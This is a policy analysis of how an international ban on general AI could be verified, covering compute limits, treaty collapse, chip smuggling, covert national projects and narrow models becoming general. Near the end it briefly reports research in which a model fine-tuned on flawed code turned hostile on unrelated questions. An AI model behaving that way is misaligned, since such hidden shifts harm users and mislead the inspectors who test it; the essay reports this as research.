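In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres. They expected this to become possible after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that many small data centres can train a large model together and that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of chips for secret work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues similarly concluded in *Verification methods for international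 AI agreements* (2024) that inspectors can see how big a data centre is but would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an illegal training run.

Building new monitoring functions into AI chips would take years, and a rival could never rule out a hidden function, because nobody can examine the whole of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices, such as monitors on the network cables, which engineers might design and install in as little as several months of focused work. Rivals could make these devices together in older factories that hold fewer secrets.

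Such a device would record a cryptographic commitment, a short string that ties the owner to specific data without revealing them. The owner would later take the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. A program there would check that the data matched the string and that the run had obeyed the rules, and only the verdict would leave the building. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the same commitments. The neutral data centre is the weak point because it faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

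Others expect faster progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed US–China deal, puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. A first version might take that long and a worldwide system five years, but a regime that began tomorrow would have neither. Scher and colleagues would fill the gap with inspectors who stay on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not determine. This would work technically, but it would be very expensive, and governments would come under pressure to accept weaker checks.

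Governments may also resist inspection because they fear spying. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. With AI, records of chip use can reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Daley is discussing an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs. A ban would reduce the problem in one respect, since laboratories would have no frontier training runs to hide, but it would need a higher standard of proof.

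Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to detect forbidden uses of an existing model, such as research towards a better AI, than to detect the training of a new one. Because current models already speed up such research, inspectors under a freeze would have to monitor what people ask the permitted models to do.

### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, after five years a fixed limit will permit abilities that once took 243 (3^5) times as much compute. A legal training run of 10^24 operations would then produce a model as able as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations today, which is 24 times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

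More recent estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same ability with less compute, and finds reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about tenfold a year. The paper has few data points and describes its method as "quite unreliable".

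*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. The usual estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years, but at a very small scale of 10^16 operations the gain could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain after five years | Years until a run of 10^24 matches one of 10^26 today |
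|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, smallest scale) | 4.5 times | 15 |
| 2-fold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end) | 32 times | 6.6 |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 6-fold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end) | 7,776 times | 2.6 |
| 10-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median) | 100,000 times | 2 |

The threefold figure is a reasonable middle estimate, and the tenfold one is too weakly supported to plan around. The 1.35-fold figure is probably too optimistic for this purpose, because the treaty's limit is a hundred million times larger than the runs it describes. Still, that figure suggests that developers who must stay small would gain less from new algorithms than today's leading companies do.

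Progress also comes in jumps. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A compute limit might therefore work for years and then fail within months of a single discovery.

Officials could lower the limit in response. Under the treaty, the head of its technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it there. But a lower limit on training is useful only if inspectors also watch smaller groups of chips, which soon becomes impractical.

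### What sixteen unmonitored chips can do

Anyone could own 16 H100s without telling the inspectors. One H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format in which the treaty counts, so 16 of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16. Training typically achieves about half of this at best, or 7.9 × 10^15 a second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin, would take about two weeks. A run of 10^24, the level at which the ban begins, would take a hundred times as long, or about four years. The chips run twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so the same runs would take one week and two years, as Scher and colleagues calculate.

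So the small cluster can easily evade monitoring, but it would need years to break the ban itself. That is acceptable as long as algorithms don't improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today will take a ninth as many two years from now, and the same 16 chips could reach it in about five months. Five years from now, they could reach it in six days.

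To keep the original margin of safety, officials would also have to cut the permitted cluster size threefold each year, and it would fall below one H100 after two and a half years. Governments would then need to regulate ordinary computers. This might involve tradable quotas for consumer chips, or redesigned chips that people can't use to train AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under the US–China deal that the article discusses, governments might need such measures once consumer hardware production was heading for about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

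Small clusters can also modify models that already exist. The treaty would limit further training of older models to 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about five months. Much less training than that can still matter, and Harack and colleagues consider further training nearly impossible to govern fully once many people have copies of a model's weights.

### Restricting research

To keep compute limits effective for longer, Scher and colleagues would forbid or control work on better training methods for general AI, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Such chips would make a hidden data centre smaller and harder to find.

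Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. There are precedents. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, which kept them from selling their skills elsewhere.

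The free-speech objection is serious, because the treaty would restrict teaching and publishing as well as experiments. American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped its case against The Progressive, a magazine that had planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. AI research is much more closely connected with ordinary science and business than bomb design is, so a ban would affect many more people. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a far greater threat to freedom. That argument is persuasive only to those who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon.

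Governments also probably could not enforce the ban. Developing a new algorithm doesn't require a factory or power station, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with common hardware might develop an alternative to today's methods unnoticed. Their count of researchers is also out of date, because anyone could still use models that are excellent at mathematics and programming under a freeze, so a small group could do work that once took a large team. Companies could block requests for help with this work on their own servers, but nobody could block them on downloaded models.

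Even so, the restrictions would slow algorithmic progress considerably. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and publications, and would change subject if the law required it. Large experiments would need chips that inspectors monitor. A ban could plausibly cut the rate of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to between a quarter and a half of what it is now. The 243-fold gain would then take 10 to 20 years instead of five. A fixed limit would therefore stay useful for one or two decades, unless somebody made a discovery as important as the transformer.

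### How arms-control agreements end

Governments might abandon the agreement before its limits become ineffective. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which came into force in 1994. Astral Codex Ten notes that it and its successor, New START, held for decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023. New START expired in 2026. By contrast, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief barely lasted two years. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

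An agreement without an end date can fail too. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better. It came into force in 1970, governments extended it indefinitely in 1995, and 191 countries belong to it. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not stop it. A treaty against nuclear weapons can still do a great deal of good despite four exceptions, but a single exception could defeat a treaty against superintelligence.

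These cases allow a very rough estimate of how often such agreements collapse. START and New START ran for 29 years before the suspension, the Iran deal for about two, the missile treaty for 32 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 56 so far. That is three collapses in a combined 119 years, or about 2.5% a year. Four famous agreements are a tiny sample, so they only loosely support a figure of around 3%.

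A 3% yearly risk of collapse compounds to 46% over 20 years, because the chance that the agreement survives that long is 0.97^20, or 54%.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 3% | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

An AI ban could easily be less stable than the agreements behind the estimate. A country might lose a great deal of growth by giving up better AI, whereas it loses little money by giving up some of its missiles. Cheating also takes fewer resources as algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten says that a deal would probably collapse if nothing happened for fifty years, so governments should aim to get what they want from it within a decade or two. But fear of extinction is a stronger motive than most treaties have had, and a serious AI accident might strengthen support for the ban.

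Scher and colleagues try to make their proposed agreement difficult to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

This threat is credible against small countries. The strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents hit Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so the threat is weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The treaty's procedures are also weak against these two countries. The council that rules on violations and approves inspections of suspicious sites would begin with only the United States and China as members, and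 it must act by consensus, so each could block a ruling against itself. The other would still have its own intelligence services and would probably treat such a block as a bad sign, but by then the agreement would already be close to collapse.

### The chips left behind

Chips built during an agreement would still be there if it collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would hold back software progress from about 2030 while companies kept building data centres. Davidson compares the idle computing power to dry tinder piled inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

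The danger he has in mind is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Under the plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5^2) as fast, and one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 625 times (5^4) as fast and take less than a day. Defectors could also immediately use any algorithms that researchers had published but the agreement had forbidden.

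This speed makes collapse more dangerous and also more likely, because each government would fear that a rival could win within days and would be tempted to move first. How much this matters depends on how risky an uncontrolled race would otherwise be. Davidson points out that someone who thinks such a race is 99% likely to end in extinction loses little by making it faster, but someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual, could lose a lot.

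The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing the deal through mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, with the roles reversed. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy its computers.

Davidson doubts that anyone could detect a violation and respond within days, and he doubts even more that a government would choose to. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage the victim of a violation from enforcing the deal, because the victim would lose its own data centres in return, along with much of its economy if the deal also covered factories and robots. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, which would create an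 obvious new danger. He leans towards having governments stop building chips and allow software to improve slowly instead.

The objection applies less strongly to a narrow-only regime. Scher and colleagues would forbid research on better chips, and their treaty would let officials limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. If computing power grew only tenfold before the regime collapsed, an explosion that would take a year today would take about ten weeks. Restrictions on research would also leave fewer unused algorithms. Yet existing chips and frozen models would remain, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could use them to break out quickly. They write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling them would be safer, but it would end most current uses of AI, including many narrow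 ones, so it would be much harder to agree on.

### A range for leakage by breakdown

If the regime has a 1.5% to 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 26% to 64% chance of collapsing within 20 years, with a central estimate of 46%. Some collapses would not lead to forbidden general AI, because governments sometimes negotiate a replacement, as they did when New START succeeded START. But with the chips still in place, perhaps four in five collapses would lead to it. The chance of a collapse within 20 years that leads to forbidden general AI is therefore 21% to 51%, with a central estimate of 36%.

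The limits might also fail while the agreement survives, because of a sudden advance in algorithms or a forbidden run that inspectors miss in a declared facility. A 10% to 20% chance of this over 20 years seems reasonable, provided that officials lower the limits as algorithms improve. The central estimate for either kind of failure within 20 years is then 1 − (0.64 × 0.85), or about 45%, with a range of roughly 30% to 60%. The same method gives central estimates of about 27% over ten years and 68% over forty.

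## Could general AI be built in secret?

Inspectors at declared data centres cannot see a training run elsewhere. A government could sign the agreement, register most of its chips and use the rest for a covert project to build forbidden general AI. The project would need far less computing power than today's AI companies have, as long as it could pass the permitted level before anyone stopped it.

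### How large a hidden project could be

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. It assumes that the Chinese government begins diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States, and that both the diversion and the American enforcement are competent. Under those assumptions, the forecasters think there is an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that the chips are found later.

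For the scenario itself, the AI Futures Project assumes only about 500,000. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them working on AI research and development. The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, although the leading companies would have been only about a year away when the deal stopped them.

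A year of a large company's work can take a small project much longer because it has fewer chips for experiments, for running automated researchers and for training the final model. Larsen (2026), a list of open research questions about the *Plan A* scenario, gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because a small project can make up part of the shortfall with more efficient algorithms. But to build an equally capable AI, it needs better algorithms than a large company does, and better algorithms get harder to find as the easy ideas run out.

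The same rule gives a rough idea of how much the number of hidden chips matters. Suppose the leading company would have had 20 million H100-equivalents for research, a fifth of all research chips in use. A project with 500,000 would have a fortieth as many, so it would be slowed by a factor of about 18 (6^1.6, since 40 is about 10^1.6).

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Years needed for one year of the leader's work | Range, using Larsen's interval |
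|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 36 | 12–64 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 | 7–28 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5 | 4–10 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4.6 | 3–6 |

The expectation of more than a decade therefore depends on the smaller figure. A project with the forecasters' median number of chips might finish in seven or eight years. The table extrapolates from an estimate for a tenfold cut to much larger cuts, so it is only a rough guide. Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

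The scenario also relies on new tools. Its forecasters expect that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and ways of checking computer use without revealing secrets will make them very confident that no covert project exists. Some of those tools would probably come from the AI progress their plan permits, and a narrow-only regime would have to do without them.

### A small share against a fixed limit

The ban in the treaty by Scher and colleagues begins at 10^24 operations. A quarter of a percent of the world's chips, or 500,000 H100s, would reach that level in just under an hour and a half. This assumes that each H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of its peak speed, so that together they perform about 2 × 10^20 operations a second.

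The same chips would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, in 14 hours and 10^26 in six days. If poor connections between the chips cut their useful speed to 4% of their peak, a run of 10^24 operations would still take only 14 hours. Sixteen unmonitored chips, by comparison, would need years.

Breaking the limit would not by itself be a disaster, since training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much computation as the limit allows, and people use it every day. The limit is set low so that a developer who exceeds it slightly is still far from anything dangerous. A government with half a million hidden chips could get past that safety margin in a week, and its progress would then depend on the quality of its research.

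### What smugglers have already achieved

The best evidence on whether large numbers of chips can go missing comes from American export controls, which have kept the most advanced AI chips from legal sale to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

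Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. The first began with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted from legal channels. Most of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it on the assumption that journalists and officials find about a quarter of diverted chips. That rate is a guess, informed by how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, and could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

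Epoch AI's second method was to multiply the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 for the same period. Both estimates build on the same 2024 work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

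The trade has continued. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These numbers are small, but C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in public records. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) says that researchers reported signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models in November.

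Smugglers have therefore already moved more computing power than the AI Futures Project forecasts for a covert project. The smuggled chips make up 3% of world supply, about twice the top of the forecast range. Keeping a project secret would be harder than this comparison suggests, though. The smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, who broke no Chinese law by trading them and did not have to hide them from inspectors. Under the agreement, China would have to help find such chips, and any secret user would have to run them for years without being discovered.

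Nobody has a reliable count of existing chips to start from, which is the harder problem. If China declared its chips tomorrow, American officials could not tell whether the list was complete, because their own estimates of how many were smuggled in differ more than fivefold. Someone who helped draft the MIRI treaty has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go unregistered. These hidden chips would gradually wear out, and tight control of new production would make them hard to replace.

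### What would give a project away

Electricity use is the most obvious sign. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 500,000 would need about 700 megawatts, comparable to the output of a large power station. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but a project on this scale would still need substations, cooling plant and a lot of construction, all visible by satellite.

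None of this proves what a building is for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not come into force, would let inspectors investigate events detected by remote sensors. An underground explosion shakes the ground in a recognisable way, but a training run produces only heat, which many ordinary industrial processes also produce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer to track the chips. Tracking works much better for future chips than for those sold before the agreement.

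The greatest danger to a covert project's secrecy may be people, since it would need researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and the MIRI treaty would protect and reward researchers who report violations. Foreign intelligence services would also notice if well-known scientists stopped publishing or moved to unexplained jobs. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will fill the world with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more valuable.

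MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that chip tracking, whistleblowers and surprise inspections would make a large secret training network "highly unlikely" to stay hidden. That seems right for a project that needs access to very many sites. It is less convincing for a powerful government that can keep a project within its own military facilities, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome and where China or the United States could use its veto to keep them out.

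### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Governments have kept a very large treaty violation secret before. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network of institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole Soviet biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

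In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the story plausible. Strong evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

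An AI project should be easier to expose than the Soviet programme. The convention had no inspectors, and an AI project needs hundreds of megawatts and parts that only a few companies in the world can make, while a germ laboratory needs neither. Most AI researchers today can also travel and speak to foreigners far more freely than Soviet citizens could. But almost none of the thousands of people who knew about the Soviet programme gave it away in 17 years, which is evidence against the idea that a secret cannot last once that many people know it.

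The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that suspicion may not be enough to stop a secret project. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in 1980, but the work continued for another decade because the evidence was open to dispute. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden chips likewise counts chips as hidden unless there is unambiguous evidence of them. Some projects using those chips would arouse serious suspicion, and a government would then have to decide whether to threaten a nuclear power on the basis of satellite photographs and rumours.

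### Would frightened governments cheat?

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that governments would sign such an agreement only if they believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, and a government that believes this has no reason to build it in secret. Members of the MIRI team expect this fear to lead governments to enforce the treaty. They expect leaders to demand convincing proof of compliance from one another, to pay for much better monitoring if the first version proved inadequate, and to treat a covert project as a threat to their own survival.

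This assumes that every leader is sufficiently afraid of losing control of a superintelligence. For a rough calculation, suppose a leader thinks losing control of one would be ten times as bad as controlling it would be good. If *m* is the chance of losing control, building it looks attractive when 1 − *m* is greater than 10*m*, or when *m* is below 1 in 11 (about 9%). A leader who puts the risk at 20% would keep the agreement, but one who puts it at 5% would be tempted to cheat unless the likely punishment were severe.

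Many informed people have estimates on either side of that line, and a government's view can change with its leader. The calculation also implies that the government most likely to cheat is the one least worried about misalignment, which would probably take the fewest precautions. Scher and Thiergart accept that some governments may see a strategic benefit in cheating, and they call the risk of defection substantial.

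Even a government that fears superintelligence may be tempted to build it in secret if it believes a rival is already doing so. From its point of view, keeping its promise would no longer prevent the disaster and might only ensure that the rival wins. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his Soviet colleagues had believed the Americans also had a secret programme, although the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969.

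A covert project would also gain more by succeeding under a narrow-only regime than in *AI 2040*, where legal AI keeps improving under supervision and a small covert project would struggle to get ahead. With legal work on general AI frozen, a government that made modest progress every year could be far ahead of any legal competitor after fifteen years.

Fear would probably prevent most attempts in the first few years, when the reasons for the agreement were fresh. It would be a weaker protection over two decades, as leaders changed, nothing terrible happened, and military planners in each country kept asking what the other side was doing.

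### Why a leaked algorithm may matter more than a chip

Doubling a hidden stock of 500,000 chips requires another 500,000 chips, along with buildings and electricity for them. A better algorithm takes up no space, and someone can copy it without taking it from its owner. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a project with 500,000 chips can do what would previously have taken five million. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing 4.5 million extra chips, but they might never learn that the project had obtained the new method.

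Hidden projects may already have enough hardware. By a common but very uncertain estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the speed of one H100 chip. On that measure, half a million of these chips would match as many brains. But nobody yet knows which algorithms would make chips learn as efficiently as brains do.

Chip controls do little to stop small-scale research. A member of the MIRI team cites an early count in which researchers developed and tested about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But many of these ideas need large experiments before anyone can rely on them. A government with hidden chips could run those experiments, so it would gain more than most from research done elsewhere, including work that other countries' scientists did illegally or before the ban.

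The MIRI treaty would restrict AI research, so a covert project would have less to copy than under *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan. *AI 2040* would make all AI research public and rely on the honest companies' much greater computing power to keep them ahead of a covert project. The treaty's restrictions would not stop a covert project's own researchers, who could use the frozen models in their work.

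Stolen weights would save even more time than a leaked algorithm, because a finished model contains the results of both the research and the computation. The plan partly depends on whether companies can prevent such thefts, which Larsen lists as an open question. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

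A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Mahmood's testimony to a House committee cites a February 2026 OpenAI memo accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the accusation. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) urges similar caution about recent claims that a suspected Chinese agent targeted the head of Nvidia, and does not consider the episode evidence of a coordinated campaign.

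A covert project might need years to reproduce some of what AI companies have built, such as large collections of training tasks, software fitted closely to particular chips, and methods that only work at very large scale. Leaked research papers would help only a little. A freeze would also end the supply of better models to steal or copy. The risk is therefore greatest at the start, when a government can hide the best existing models and methods along with its chips.

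### A range for leakage by secrecy

A covert project would defeat the regime only if a capable government started it, nobody exposed it in time, and its researchers succeeded. Success here means building a system that could cause the disasters the ban is meant to prevent, because a model slightly better than the frozen ones would break the rules but add little danger.

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely it is to be exposed. The Soviet bioweapons programme lasted about 17 years before a defector revealed it, which suggests a yearly chance of exposure of about 6% under a treaty with no inspectors, though a single case is very weak evidence. A chip register, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers should raise that chance, perhaps to 10%.

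| Yearly chance of exposure | Still secret after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 73% | 54% | 40% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

Better algorithms therefore help a covert project finish sooner, and a project that takes five years instead of ten also gives other governments less time to find it. The middle row implies that other governments would expose 65% of ten-year projects. One commenter on *AI 2040* who favours a complete halt gave a similar estimate, putting the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70%.

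There is perhaps an even chance that at least one capable government would start a serious project within 20 years. Fear is a reason to put the chance lower, while the Soviet case and the number of leadership changes are reasons to put it higher. A project that stays secret would also have about an even chance of success. One with 1.5 million chips that began early would probably finish, but one with 500,000 might not, especially if it started late or if dangerous general AI was still several years away when the ban began.

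| Within 20 years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable government starts a project | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Nobody exposes it in time | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| It produces dangerous general AI | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All three | 2% | 9% | 27% |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a reasonable range for the chance of secret success is 3% to 20%, with a central estimate of 9%. This estimate applies only while the agreement holds. If other governments expose a project and its owner refuses to stop, the agreement breaks down, and the 45% estimate for breakdown and failed limits already includes that case. The chance of secret success would be higher under a superintelligence ban, perhaps twice as high, because the project could use legal human-level AI to do its research.

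The central estimate falls to about 3% over ten years, since few projects would have time to finish, and rises to about 14% over forty years.

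## Do specialist systems stay narrow?

General AI could come from a covert project that breaks the rules, but it could also come from drift toward generality in work that everyone considers legal. A company building a medical model might train it on more and more subjects to improve its diagnoses, or might start from a general model and leave most of the general ability in place. Other developers might join many specialist systems under a coordinating program. Customers might let an advisory tool act for them, and engineers might use specialist coding systems to work out how to build a general one.

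### When breadth improves a specialist

A developer sometimes gets better results on one task by training on many. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with an artificial puzzle. They gave small neural networks strings of 64 ones and zeros and asked whether the number of ones at certain positions was odd or even. The networks had to discover which positions mattered. In the hard version, 16 positions mattered. In each of four easy versions, a different four of those 16 mattered.

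None of the 40 networks that trained only on the hard version learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the easy versions, 27 of 40 learned the hard version, most of them within about 200 million examples. These networks probably learned the four easy answers first and then combined them. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, so a network that must find all 16 at once has almost nothing to guide it.

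Michaud and his co-authors call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a library of text. Their result shows that some narrow skills may require broad training, but not how many.

Tests on language models have had mixed results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The model tended to lose other abilities when it was trained to imitate worked solutions, but its gains carried over to other subjects when it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards right answers. Reinforcement learning is now the standard way to train models to reason, so a developer who wants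 a model only for mathematics may get one that is better at reasoning in general.

Competition results also favour general models over specialised ones. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems specialised in mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some. A year later a version of the company's general Gemini model solved five within the time limit for human contestants. In programming, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares a model that used hand-written contest strategies with a later model, o3, that used none. On the problems of the 2024 informatics olympiad, the specialised model scored 213 points under the contest's rules and o3 scored 396, enough for a gold medal.

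These comparisons don't isolate the effect of generality, because the general models were also newer and used more computation. But the trend has continued. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, a general model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Under a strict rule, mathematicians would have to give up the kind of system used to produce their field's biggest recent results, and developers of mathematical software would have a lasting reason to make it more general.

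### Where specialists still win

Specialist systems do best when data are plentiful and look nothing like ordinary text. Google DeepMind's GenCast, trained on decades of weather records, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures in 2024. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and has not gained other skills. Chess programs have been superhuman for more than two decades and still play only chess. Training a weather model on legal texts would not improve its forecasts, so systems in fields like these are unlikely to become more general through training on broader data.

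Some of these specialist systems are very large. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Although Evo 2 cannot hold a conversation, it would need the treaty's exemption for application-specific AI. Each such exemption gives a developer a legal reason to own a large cluster of chips, and inspectors then have to check that nobody uses it for anything broader.

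### Specialists made from general models

Most products sold as specialists are not narrow in this sense. Michaud and colleagues note that developers who want a model for one field usually take a general model and train it further in that field.

FutureHouse, a non-profit, built the chemistry model ether0 by training a general language model with 24 billion parameters on about 640,000 chemistry problems (Narayanan and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). Ether0 then designed molecules better than the leading general models and human experts did, which suggests that a small model can beat a much larger one at a well-defined task. But ether0 started as a general model, and extra training in chemistry doesn't reliably erase what that model knew about other subjects.

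Extra training in one area can also change a model's behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. An inspector who tests a coding product only on code would miss both such side effects and the general abilities the model retains.

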